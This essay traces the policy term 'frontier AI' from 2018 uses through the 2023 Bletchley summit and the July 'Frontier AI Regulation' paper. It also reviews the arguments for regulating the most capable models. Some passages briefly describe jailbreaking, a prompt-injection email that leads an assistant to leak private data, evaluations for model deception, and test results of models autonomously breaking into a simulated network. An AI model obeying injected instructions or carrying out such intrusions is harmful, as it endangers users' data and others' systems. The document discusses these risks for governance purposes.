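# The term "frontier AI": its origin in 2023 policy debate and the arguments over it

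## Why governments needed a name for the most capable AI models in 2023

"Frontier AI" is a policy term for the most capable general AI models of a given time or, on some definitions, for models capable enough to be severely dangerous. Few people outside AI research used it before 2023. By the end of that year, the British government had held an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The term has had critics from the start. Some find it too vague to use in regulation, some consider it marketing, and some object that it concentrates governance on a few very large developers. The term's appeal and the objections to it both go back to the first half of 2023, when governments faced a new kind of AI model that they had no specific term for.

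### How developers build a large language model

Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text, such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. An LLM consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Developers set these numbers in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, describes both stages for a general audience.

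In pre-training, the developer runs millions or billions of documents through the model. The model predicts each next word, at random at first, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is the next word in the document, so developers can use enormous amounts of text. A fully pre-trained model predicts the next word of a random document much better than people do. It can also translate, write code and answer exam questions, although nobody trained it separately for each task. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on curated examples to improve it at particular tasks or steer its behaviour.

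Pre-training uses the vast majority of the computation, while fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools such as a web browser use a small fraction. A few well-funded organisations therefore make the strongest models, and a much larger number of businesses build products on top of them. Regulators were used to dealing with the businesses that sell the final product, such as a medical device or a credit score.

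### Training compute, and who could afford it

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when the Act's drafters proposed it, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

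Developers kept raising these totals because doing so improved their models. According to the UK government, the compute used in training grew by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regularities that let a developer predict how far the error in next-word prediction will fall for a given amount of compute and data. A company could therefore be fairly sure that a larger model would be better, but the laws did not let it predict which particular skills would improve. Developers and users have repeatedly found abilities in released models that testing had missed, though researchers disagree about whether some of the apparent jumps in ability were as sudden as they looked.

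Training the most capable models was already expensive in 2023. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that hardware and energy for the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. Because chips outlast a training run, for hardware they counted only the value it lost during the run, assuming a chip keeps about 72% of its purchase price after a year. Buying the same hardware outright would have cost about $800 million.

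The $800 million figure is the better guide to who could compete, because it is closer to what a newcomer would have had to raise. The $40 million figure approximates the cost to a company that already had the machines and would go on using them. A newcomer could also rent, if a cloud company had enough chips free, but this cost on average about twice the lower estimate. The final run is also only part of the expense. Experiments and failed attempts bring the compute for developing a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, and research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely.

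Costs of this kind had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the first billion-dollar training run would take place by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected spending close to that level as early as 2024. Data-centre building has not slowed since, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts newly announced investments by AI and cloud companies at hundreds of billions of dollars in total.

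### Three names already in use

Three terms for broad or advanced AI systems were already in use, but none referred specifically to the models that had begun to worry officials.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It means any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. One of their examples is BERT, a language model that Google's search engine had come to depend on. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and that other people build on it. They also chose "foundation" because a bad foundation endangers everything above it. Similarly, if a model contains a bias, every product adapted from it may inherit that bias.

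The definition does not depend on how capable a model is. BERT and GPT-4 are both foundation models, although GPT-4 can do much that BERT cannot. This suited the Stanford researchers, who were describing a change in how people build AI, but it made the category very large for officials trying to decide which models to inspect before release.

The European Union's term was "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks, whether or not it is among the most capable. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI by use, with strict rules for high-risk uses, and systems without one fixed use fitted badly into that scheme. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, therefore added a separate part on "general purpose AI systems" to its draft of 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared.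 The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines these as systems that the provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation and question answering, and that people may use in many contexts. On a natural reading, this definition would include a good translation program.

The final Act has a tighter test. As the European Commission quotes it, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models, which can produce text, images, audio or video, as the typical example. GPT-4 clearly qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does not, because it is extremely good at only one thing. Even a model that passes this test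 can be fairly weak.

The remaining term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, has the opposite fault. The Hartree Centre's *AI* (2023), a glossary from a British public supercomputing centre, defines AGI as a hypothetical agent able to learn any task that humans can perform. Such an agent could learn surgery, patent law and plumbing, each as well as a person could. OpenAI's founders set out to build such a system in 2015, so the term mattered a good deal inside the industry. But by this definition nobody had built AGI in 2023, so government rules written for it would not have covered any existing model.

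### Governments after ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. GPT-4 followed in March. The same month, the UK government published its plan for AI regulation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), though most of the thinking behind it predated both releases. The plan's principle was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers reasoned, sensibly enough, that a chatbot summarising a long article poses different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, so the medical regulator should deal with the medical advice and the summaries needed little attention.

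Foundation models did not fit this plan well, as the government acknowledged in the same document. An LLM used in search engines, medical devices and legal services does not fall squarely within any one regulator's remit. A defect in it could quickly affect every product built on it, and it was unclear whether the developer or the business using the model should be responsible for the result. Yet the government concluded that specific action on foundation models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. It did suggest monitoring the compute used to train LLMs, since compute is easier to measure than data or talent, perhaps by requiring developers to report models "over a certain size". This proposal was specifically about the largest models, but the white paper has no separate name for them.

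The EU institutions in Brussels were using different terms. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and its additions concerned "foundation models" and "generative AI", according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council's draft had brought general-purpose AI into the Act seven months earlier, though Ritchie and colleagues credit the Parliament with doing so that June. People often used "foundation model", "generative AI" and, once it arrived, "frontier AI" interchangeably, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of 69 terms for advanced AI systems.

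Britain first used the Stanford term, "foundation model". In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to build national capability and encourage the adoption of safe models. By June the emphasis had moved to safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a press release of 18 June, uses another of the available terms to define foundation models, describing them as general-purpose AI systems trained on massive data sets. Its examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Thousands of smaller models also fit this description, but the examples were the best-known products of three of the leading developers.

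### Severe future risks and present-day harms

Much of the pressure on governments came from researchers who put severe future risks first. They worry that a sufficiently capable model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or escape human control. Because harm on that scale might be irreversible and nobody can list a new model's abilities in advance, they want checks on the developer before a model reaches the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's. The proposal thus defined the systems it covered by comparison with a single product. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Ian Hogarth, the investor whom the British government put in charge of its taskforce three months later. On 30 May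 a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the underlying technology, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Other researchers, and many campaigners, put present-day harms first: biased decisions about jobs or policing, surveillance, and poor conditions for the workers who prepare training data. They argue that these harms have already happened to identifiable people, that existing regulators could act on them now, and that political attention is limited. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues criticised the race towards ever larger language models in 2021, partly because such models absorb the prejudices of the text used to train them. Parliamentary committees had also focused on such everyday harms before concern about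 catastrophe became influential in 2023. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Commons committee concentrated on bias in 2016, and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

The two groups' concerns overlapped. The signatories of the pause letter also asked for rules on liability when AI causes harm. Bommasani and colleagues covered both inequity and deliberate misuse in the same volume, and people worried about bias also have reason to look at developers if one biased model can underlie hundreds of products. The groups disagreed mainly about priority, and the choice of term could help settle that, because the term used in a law or an invitation determines which firms, models and risks are covered. A summit on foundation models could reasonably have included biased hiring software built on a modest model,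 while one on the few models at or beyond the level of GPT-4 would have a shorter guest list and a different agenda. The British government moved towards this narrower subject later in 2023, when it renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

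## How the term spread from research papers to governments

The term "frontier AI" had been in print for at least five years when the British government used it in the name of its taskforce. Its origin came into dispute in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Jack Stilgoe, a lecturer in social studies of science at University College London, complained on social media that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in a 2023 paper "with a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and he understood that people had used the phrase earlier.

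The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich to look for earlier uses of the term. Her post on the blog Making Science Public, *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), describes her search of a dictionary, a news database and a database of academic articles.

### Uses of the phrase before 2023

The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it had one for "frontier" as an adjective meaning pioneering or at the cutting edge, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. Nerlich skimmed stories from 2006 onwards in the news database Nexis. Hundreds called AI the next or final frontier, but the phrase "frontier AI" began to appear in 2018. On 12 March that year, *China Daily* reported a promise by Wan Gang, China's science minister, to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". On 9 April, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI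 research such as deep learning". The academic database Scopus held only nine articles containing "frontier AI" and three containing "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest article in each group dated from 2019 and had Chinese authors; one article was about medicine and the other about finance.

All these writers used "frontier" as an ordinary adjective for advanced work, not as a name for a class of models. The finance article's list of frontier technologies even included expert systems, which follow hand-written rules and were an old technique by 2019. In the *China Daily* sentence, "frontier" arguably modifies "science issues" rather than AI. Nerlich found the tone neutral or positive.

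Several of the earliest examples are Chinese, but this is weak evidence that the phrase began in China. Nerlich searched news and journals, and missed a blog post by the US venture investor Matt Turck. He published *Frontier AI: How far are we from artificial “general” intelligence, really?* (2018) on 15 April, a month after the *China Daily* report. The phrase appears only in the title of the essay, which surveys the research laboratories of Google, Facebook and other large companies. Turck thought many of them were pursuing AGI, openly or otherwise. People who wanted an adjective for advanced AI research probably arrived at the phrase independently.

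According to *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, people were already calling the powerful foundation models behind chatbots "frontier AI" in 2018. Nerlich's examples support the date, but none of them is about a foundation model, and Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" only in 2021.

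By 2022 researchers were treating the largest models as a separate class. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic warned policymakers in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) about sudden jumps in what such models could do. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the full model with 175 billion managed 80%. Tests of the small versions alone would have given no reason to expect that result. Ganguli and colleagues called the class "large generative models" and noted that some people said "foundation models". Officials would later call much the same models "frontier AI".

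### From Anthropic's strategy to a British press release

Anthropic was using the word "frontier" by 8 March 2023, when it published *Core views on AI safety*. There the company gave the need for safety research on "frontier" AI systems as a major reason for its existence. It put the word in quotation marks in that passage, but not in a heading about "the role of frontier models in empirical safety".

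Anthropic used "frontier" loosely, to mean the largest and most capable AI systems, when explaining its own strategy. Its founders feared that powerful AI could be catastrophic, yet they were building it. They argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers confined to small models would miss both the problems and the remedies. Anthropic conceded that this created a difficult trade-off, because such research could also hasten the arrival of dangerous technology.

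At least one specialist thought of "frontier" as Anthropic's term. In May 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, posted a paper called *AGI labs need an internal audit function*. He argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should have a team that checks their risk management and reports directly to the board. In a footnote, he remarked that Anthropic mainly talked about "frontier models". In a later revision, he changed the title to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

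Anyone hoping to persuade officials had reason to avoid the term "AGI labs". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI governance researchers, observes that many people seem to find "AGI" off-putting. "Frontier AI" sounded more ordinary, and people could use it without taking a position on whether machines would ever match humans.

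The same month, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which called on developers to test their models for abilities such as deceiving people, attacking computer systems or helping to acquire weapons. They expected extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, to lie mainly at the "frontier" in the near term. They "loosely" defined a frontier model as one that is about as capable as the best existing models, or more so, and that also differs from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. They included capability because a more capable model offers more opportunities to cause harm, and difference because researchers understand an unfamiliar model less well.

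In this paper, "frontier" mostly meant a place. One diagram shows leading developers pushing the frontier outwards, towards points where extreme risks might lie. Shevlane and colleagues usually called the models themselves "general-purpose models", though they also wrote of "frontier models" and "frontier AI developers". Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

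The British government took up the word within weeks, before anyone had proposed it as a category for regulation. On 7 June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, was in Washington to announce the AI summit. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and described OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the "three most advanced frontier AI labs". No earlier official use is known.

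How the word reached the press office is unclear. Sunak had met the heads of the three companies in Downing Street in May, and Anthropic was by then using the word in public, so it may have come from the companies. Officials could just as well have picked it up from Shevlane and colleagues, or from the researchers they were consulting. The government did not yet use it consistently. Eleven days later, when ministers announced that Ian Hogarth would lead the new taskforce, they still described its subject as foundation models.

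### The July paper and its authors

The term acquired its regulatory meaning on 6 July, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards for the developers of certain models, require those developers to register and report their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The paper avoided calling these models "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using that term in the AI Act and because it had a smaller class in mind. It instead defined them as foundation models that are highly capable and could pose severe risks to public safety.

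This was a different kind of definition from the one in the May paper, which had defined the term by comparing models, although seven people co-wrote both papers. Nerlich also noticed that the adjective "frontier", which had long suggested boldness and discovery, was now used as a warning.

In their abstract, Anderljung and colleagues introduce "what we term 'frontier AI' models", which a reader could easily take to mean that they coined the term. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, written in the weeks before the summit, credited OpenAI with coining it in a white paper of 6 July. Stilgoe made the same claim, but the article also quotes him on a different point, so the two claims may not be independent.

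"An OpenAI paper" is a poor description, given the list of authors. Four of the 24 list OpenAI as an affiliation. They are Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who was also at the University of Toronto. Yonadav Shavit is listed under Harvard University, with a footnote saying he did the work as an OpenAI contractor. Two authors were from Google DeepMind, one was from Microsoft, and one was from Cohere For AI, the research arm of another AI company. None were from Anthropic. Counting Shavit, nine authors had a declared tie to an AI company and 15 did not. Four authors were from GovAI, as many as from OpenAI, including Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who later co-wrote the history *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The others were mainly from universities and think tanks, and two were from a law firm.

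A count of authors understates OpenAI's part, though. The paper credits three authors, Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, with significant contributions that included writing and research, and two of them worked at OpenAI. Nerlich records that the company also put the paper on its website when it came out. However, according to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not imply that a person's employer endorses the paper, or even that the person agrees with all of it.

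Stilgoe could fairly have said that OpenAI staff helped give the term its regulatory meaning, but the company did not coin it. *China Daily* and Turck had used the words together in 2018, and Anthropic was writing about frontier models four months before the July paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh had a better case for treating that paper as the first proper definition, provided the loose one in May does not count. If it does, the first definition came from a group in which Google DeepMind had the most authors. Stilgoe's larger complaint, about the industry's influence on the government, hardly depends on who coined the term, because people employed by AI companies contributed to both definitions.

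The small group of people involved had other connections too. Those whom Anderljung and colleagues thanked for feedback included Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote the May paper, and Rishi Bommasani, first author of the paper that had introduced "foundation model". Four days after the July paper appeared, Anderljung, Schuett and their GovAI colleague Robert Trager published a short post about it, with a slightly reworded definition that a government department soon drew on.

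### The companies adopt the name

On 21 July several leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the White House. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Anthropic's commitments included testing its systems for risks before and after release, sharing safety information with governments and other companies, and investing in safety research before deploying "frontier models". The summary was written later and may not preserve the pledges' wording, so it does not establish that the American government had adopted the term.

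On 26 July 2023, four companies announced a new industry body in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Launch Frontier Model Forum*. Its aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the companies planned a public library of tests for frontier models and secure channels for sharing safety information between companies and governments. They also offered to contribute to international efforts, including those of the G7 and the OECD.

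The Forum used the term to decide who could join. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to take part in joint projects. A university group that only studied such models or a business that built products on somebody else's model would not qualify.

The companies' definition covered large models with a wide range of abilities that go beyond those of the most advanced existing models. It did not mention danger, although staff from three of the four companies, all except Anthropic, had co-written the July paper, which had made danger central to its definition only 20 days earlier. The announcement does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that few companies would want to join a body if membership meant declaring their own products a severe threat to public safety. The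 term now had two definitions, one from a mixed group of researchers and one from an industry body, and the British government went on to use both.

### The taskforce changes its name

The British government used "frontier" for the summit and "foundation model" for the taskforce until September, when it adopted a single vocabulary for both. On 4 September, it published five objectives for the summit. The first three referred to "frontier AI": a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international collaboration on its safety, and measures that individual organisations should take.

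Three days later the taskforce changed its name to reflect what it intended to examine. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report written by Hogarth, explained the change in terms of risk. A system that approaches human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and one that becomes better at modelling biology could increase the danger of biological weapons. Hogarth wanted a neutral body to test for such abilities, since the companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

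When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar had three years of it and had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth said the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the government's researchers deep access to their models.

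*UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on 19 September, similarly said that the new name explicitly acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier, particularly from systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The taskforce had already turned towards safety by June, before it was renamed.

The July authors influenced the government's definition of the term. When the government announced the new name, it described "highly capable foundation models" with capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". The full sentence, which Nerlich quotes, matches the definition in GovAI's post of 10 July word for word.

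The taskforce drew on people who already used the term, so it had little need to get it from the companies. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the May paper, joined its advisory board, alongside the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and other security officials. Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote both the May and July papers, worked with the taskforce on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. These links do not establish who suggested the taskforce's new name.

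Other parts of the British state kept the older term "foundation models". On 18 September the Competition and Markets Authority published its initial review of the market in "AI Foundation Models". The term suited a competition regulator, which is interested in everyone who builds and sells such models, including the weaker firms. Even the statement to Parliament referred at one point to "frontier AI and foundation models" together.

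### The summit and the international use of the term

British ministers then used the term abroad. In September, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that the coming summit would aim to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI and explore its use for the public good, as UN News reported in *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.

On 26 September the UK government published *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a paper on the summit's scope. Its new definition covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", whereas the taskforce's explanation of 7 September had followed GovAI. The new wording is close to the Frontier Model Forum's, and both require that a model "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The British version adds "match or", which brings in the leading models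 already on the market. The definition no longer included danger, though the surrounding text was largely about dangerous capabilities and the two risks the summit would concentrate on, misuse and loss of control.

The government acknowledged that it had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", but did not name any of them. In less than three weeks, it had published two definitions, one based on danger and the other on comparison. Infosecurity Magazine correctly pointed out that ministers had not chosen a neutral or generally accepted term. It was also right about the connection with the Forum, but wrong about the term's origin.

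Representatives of 28 countries met with AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the summit's Bletchley Declaration, the governments agreed to support scientific research into AI safety. The term was still unfamiliar to much of the policy world. A week later, the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* opened with the questions of what "frontier artificial intelligence" was and why it had worried international leaders enough to bring them together.

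Specialists adopted the term quickly, though never universally. In the revised version of his audit paper, Schuett writes that it is used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and the organisers of the Bletchley summit and the 2024 Seoul summit. He also notes that much research on the same models still refers to foundation models, general-purpose AI, generative AI or AGI. He now uses the British government's definition of a frontier model instead of the one in the July paper, which he co-wrote.

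## The case for the term: a small class of models that needs its own rules

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a name for the most capable models because they wanted separate rules for them. The British plan and the EU's original proposal both regulated AI by its use. The group thought such rules were useful but expected them to miss some of the gravest risks. For example, a medical regulator can inspect a hospital that uses a chatbot, but a terrorist who uses the same chatbot will not seek a regulator's approval. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed regulating the developer as well, and gave three reasons, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

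### Why rules would have to begin before release

The unexpected capabilities problem is that a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has predicted or noticed. Scaling laws do not predict particular skills, such as GPT-3's sudden success at addition. Testing helps only partly, because a general model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could check. A model can also become more capable after release, as customers fine-tune it on their own data, connect it to a search engine or find better ways to prompt it. For example, telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A clean test result before release therefore covers only the ways the testers knew to use the model.

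Some researchers had already called the sudden jumps in models' abilities a mirage. If an examiner marks sums only as right or wrong, a model that gets steadily closer to the right answers will score almost nothing for a long time and then improve abruptly. Marks for closeness would show steady progress. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about the right-or-wrong measure, just as they care how often a self-driving car crashes. They added that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure will predict the result that matters. This answer is good enough for a regulator, but it also implies that better measures would reduce the problem, and they called for research to find them.

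The deployment safety problem is that a dangerous ability is hard to contain even when the developer knows about it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have repeatedly found wordings that get around this training, a practice called jailbreaking. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless could direct an AI assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Developers are often reluctant to remove the ability altogether, because it also has good uses. A model that writes persuasive text for a company can also write it for a propagandist, and the developer cannot tell in advance how people will use it.

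The proliferation problem arose because running a finished model was vastly cheaper than training it, so far more people could afford to misuse one of the best models than to build one. They might get one if the developer published it, a thief copied it or somebody else reproduced it. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that beat it on many tests. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT using LLaMA.

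The LLaMA leak is the best of these examples, because DeepMind is hardly the kind of organisation that worried the authors, and they conceded in a footnote that the cheap method used at Stanford seems to fall short of the original. They considered publishing models in general an important public good. They compared holding back the few dangerous ones to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it.

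Each problem makes the others worse. If a company releases a model without knowing about a dangerous ability, its safeguards will probably not cover that ability, and copies could reach criminals or hostile governments before anyone notices. Rules that apply only when a model is used would come too late. Rules that begin at release might also be too late, since a thief can take a model earlier and companies often use their models internally first. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should cover development, release and the period afterwards.

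The argument depends on defining a class of models, because a developer can follow rules during training only if it knows beforehand that they apply to its project. The class therefore has to be based on things the developer knows in advance, such as planned training compute, and has to include models that could turn out to be dangerous. Rules that applied only after someone had demonstrated the danger could come too late to prevent a model's release.

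All three problems also affect less capable models. People jailbreak weak chatbots too, and the authors thought many of their recommendations suitable for foundation models in general. The case for a separate class depends on how bad the consequences could be. A developer that overlooks a model's ability to write insults can deal with it afterwards, but may not get that chance if it overlooks an ability to design pathogens.

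### Sparing small and academic developers

Rules of this kind are expensive to follow, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted broad, clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. They worried that doubt about whether the rules applied would itself burden small companies and universities, whose models "will likely contribute very little to overall risk". A compute threshold suits this purpose because a developer that can pay for an enormous training run can probably also pay for compliance. Training a model at their illustrative threshold would have cost about $100 million or more.

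The class also left out specialised models, including some dangerous ones. When researchers set a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules, it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The authors left such programs to other laws. Anyone who builds a system to find poisons intends the harm or at least foresees it, which makes liability easier to establish, whereas the developer of a general model may not know what it can do.

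The authors expected smaller businesses that build products on large models to benefit too, since they could rely on the developer to have fixed some of the problems at the source. They suggested subsidies for new entrants that did fall under the rules.

This protects small developers only while capable models remain expensive to build, an assumption the authors listed among their uncertainties. They wrote that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate their use and protect society against dangerous uses.

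### The proposals and the authors' own warnings

Few good tests for dangerous abilities existed in 2023, so much of the July paper concerns how to develop standards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted AI researchers to draw them up with ethicists, academics and consumer representatives. They also proposed an initial set, under which a developer would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it, let outside experts test it, and decide on release according to a protocol fixed in advance. The developer would keep checking the model after release, for example with a lighter assessment every three months.

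The paper's examples from biology show how the release protocol would work. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions needs no extra restrictions. An assistant that can digest the scientific literature about as well as a person, but has no new insights, is an uncertain case, so the developer might release it and monitor it closely for a year. If an assistant helps to create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer could release it to customers whose identity it has checked. If an assistant can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the assistant and should consider deleting it.

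The authors suggested compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers so that regulators would know what developers were doing. They thought voluntary certification was a useful start but probably not enough. They also suggested that a public authority might name companies that broke the rules, fine them or bar them from the market.

The strictest option was to require a licence to release a model or to develop one. A release licence would resemble the rule that a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would resemble the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States, even for test flights. The authors did not recommend licences for the models of 2023, which they thought did not justify the burden. They thought licensing would become appropriate only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches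 looked inadequate.

The July paper described its proposals as one part of a wider policy and said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. But most of the paper is about future models, and that statement gives a minister no guidance on how to divide a limited budget between the two.

The authors warned that regulators would depend on companies for expertise, which could lead to regulatory capture, where public rules come to suit the firms they are meant to govern. They suggested using independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and wanted governments to be able to intervene against abuses of market dominance. Governments, they added, could abuse their new powers too, for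 narrow political ends or worse. The authors left open which agency should do the regulating, which makes it hard to judge how well their remedies would work.

### Dean Ball's argument about a small number of firms

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, also favoured concentrating on the leading developers, although he distrusted the kind of central regulator that the July paper envisaged. He doubted that any government could regulate AI in general, because the technology has too many uses and too many small developers that officials cannot easily observe. But because only a few firms build the most advanced systems, he considered this part of the industry "relatively legible to the law", meaning that officials can find out who is doing what and hold them to account without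 a large expansion of the state.

Ball thinks rules that cover only the use of AI would give the police an impossible job. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, officers would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have no duty to prevent further frauds.

He also thought that watching the leaders would give governments a preview. He estimated that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so many other people, including malicious ones, will soon be able to do what a few companies can do now. Other developers would probably copy the leaders' safety practices, too.

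But Ball thought it a mistake to regulate "frontier models". He argued that any threshold that describes today's best models will in time cover ordinary ones, and will then apply to small firms that cannot afford to comply. Companies also change their models almost weekly. Existing thresholds had missed the new "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced but gained much of their ability from training after pre-training. He preferred to regulate the company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

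Under Ball's voluntary scheme, the government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball feared that a single public regulator would attract lobbying from AI companies and from lawyers, doctors and other professions hoping to hold back products that compete with them.

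Ball's case is partly one of convenience. He explains why the leading firms are the easiest to regulate, but not whether they cause the most harm, and his argument applies to a period when there are few of them. He expected a different system to be necessary later. Still, his support is good evidence that people can favor treating these models as a special class without favoring licensing or central regulators.

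### Testing the argument against GPT-6 Astra

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. The capabilities they had in mind included carrying out cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and by the end of 2026 evaluators had much more to report on that.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, published results for three OpenAI models. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way into a well-defended network with no deliberate openings. The accompanying post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reports that both models did so in every completed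 run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

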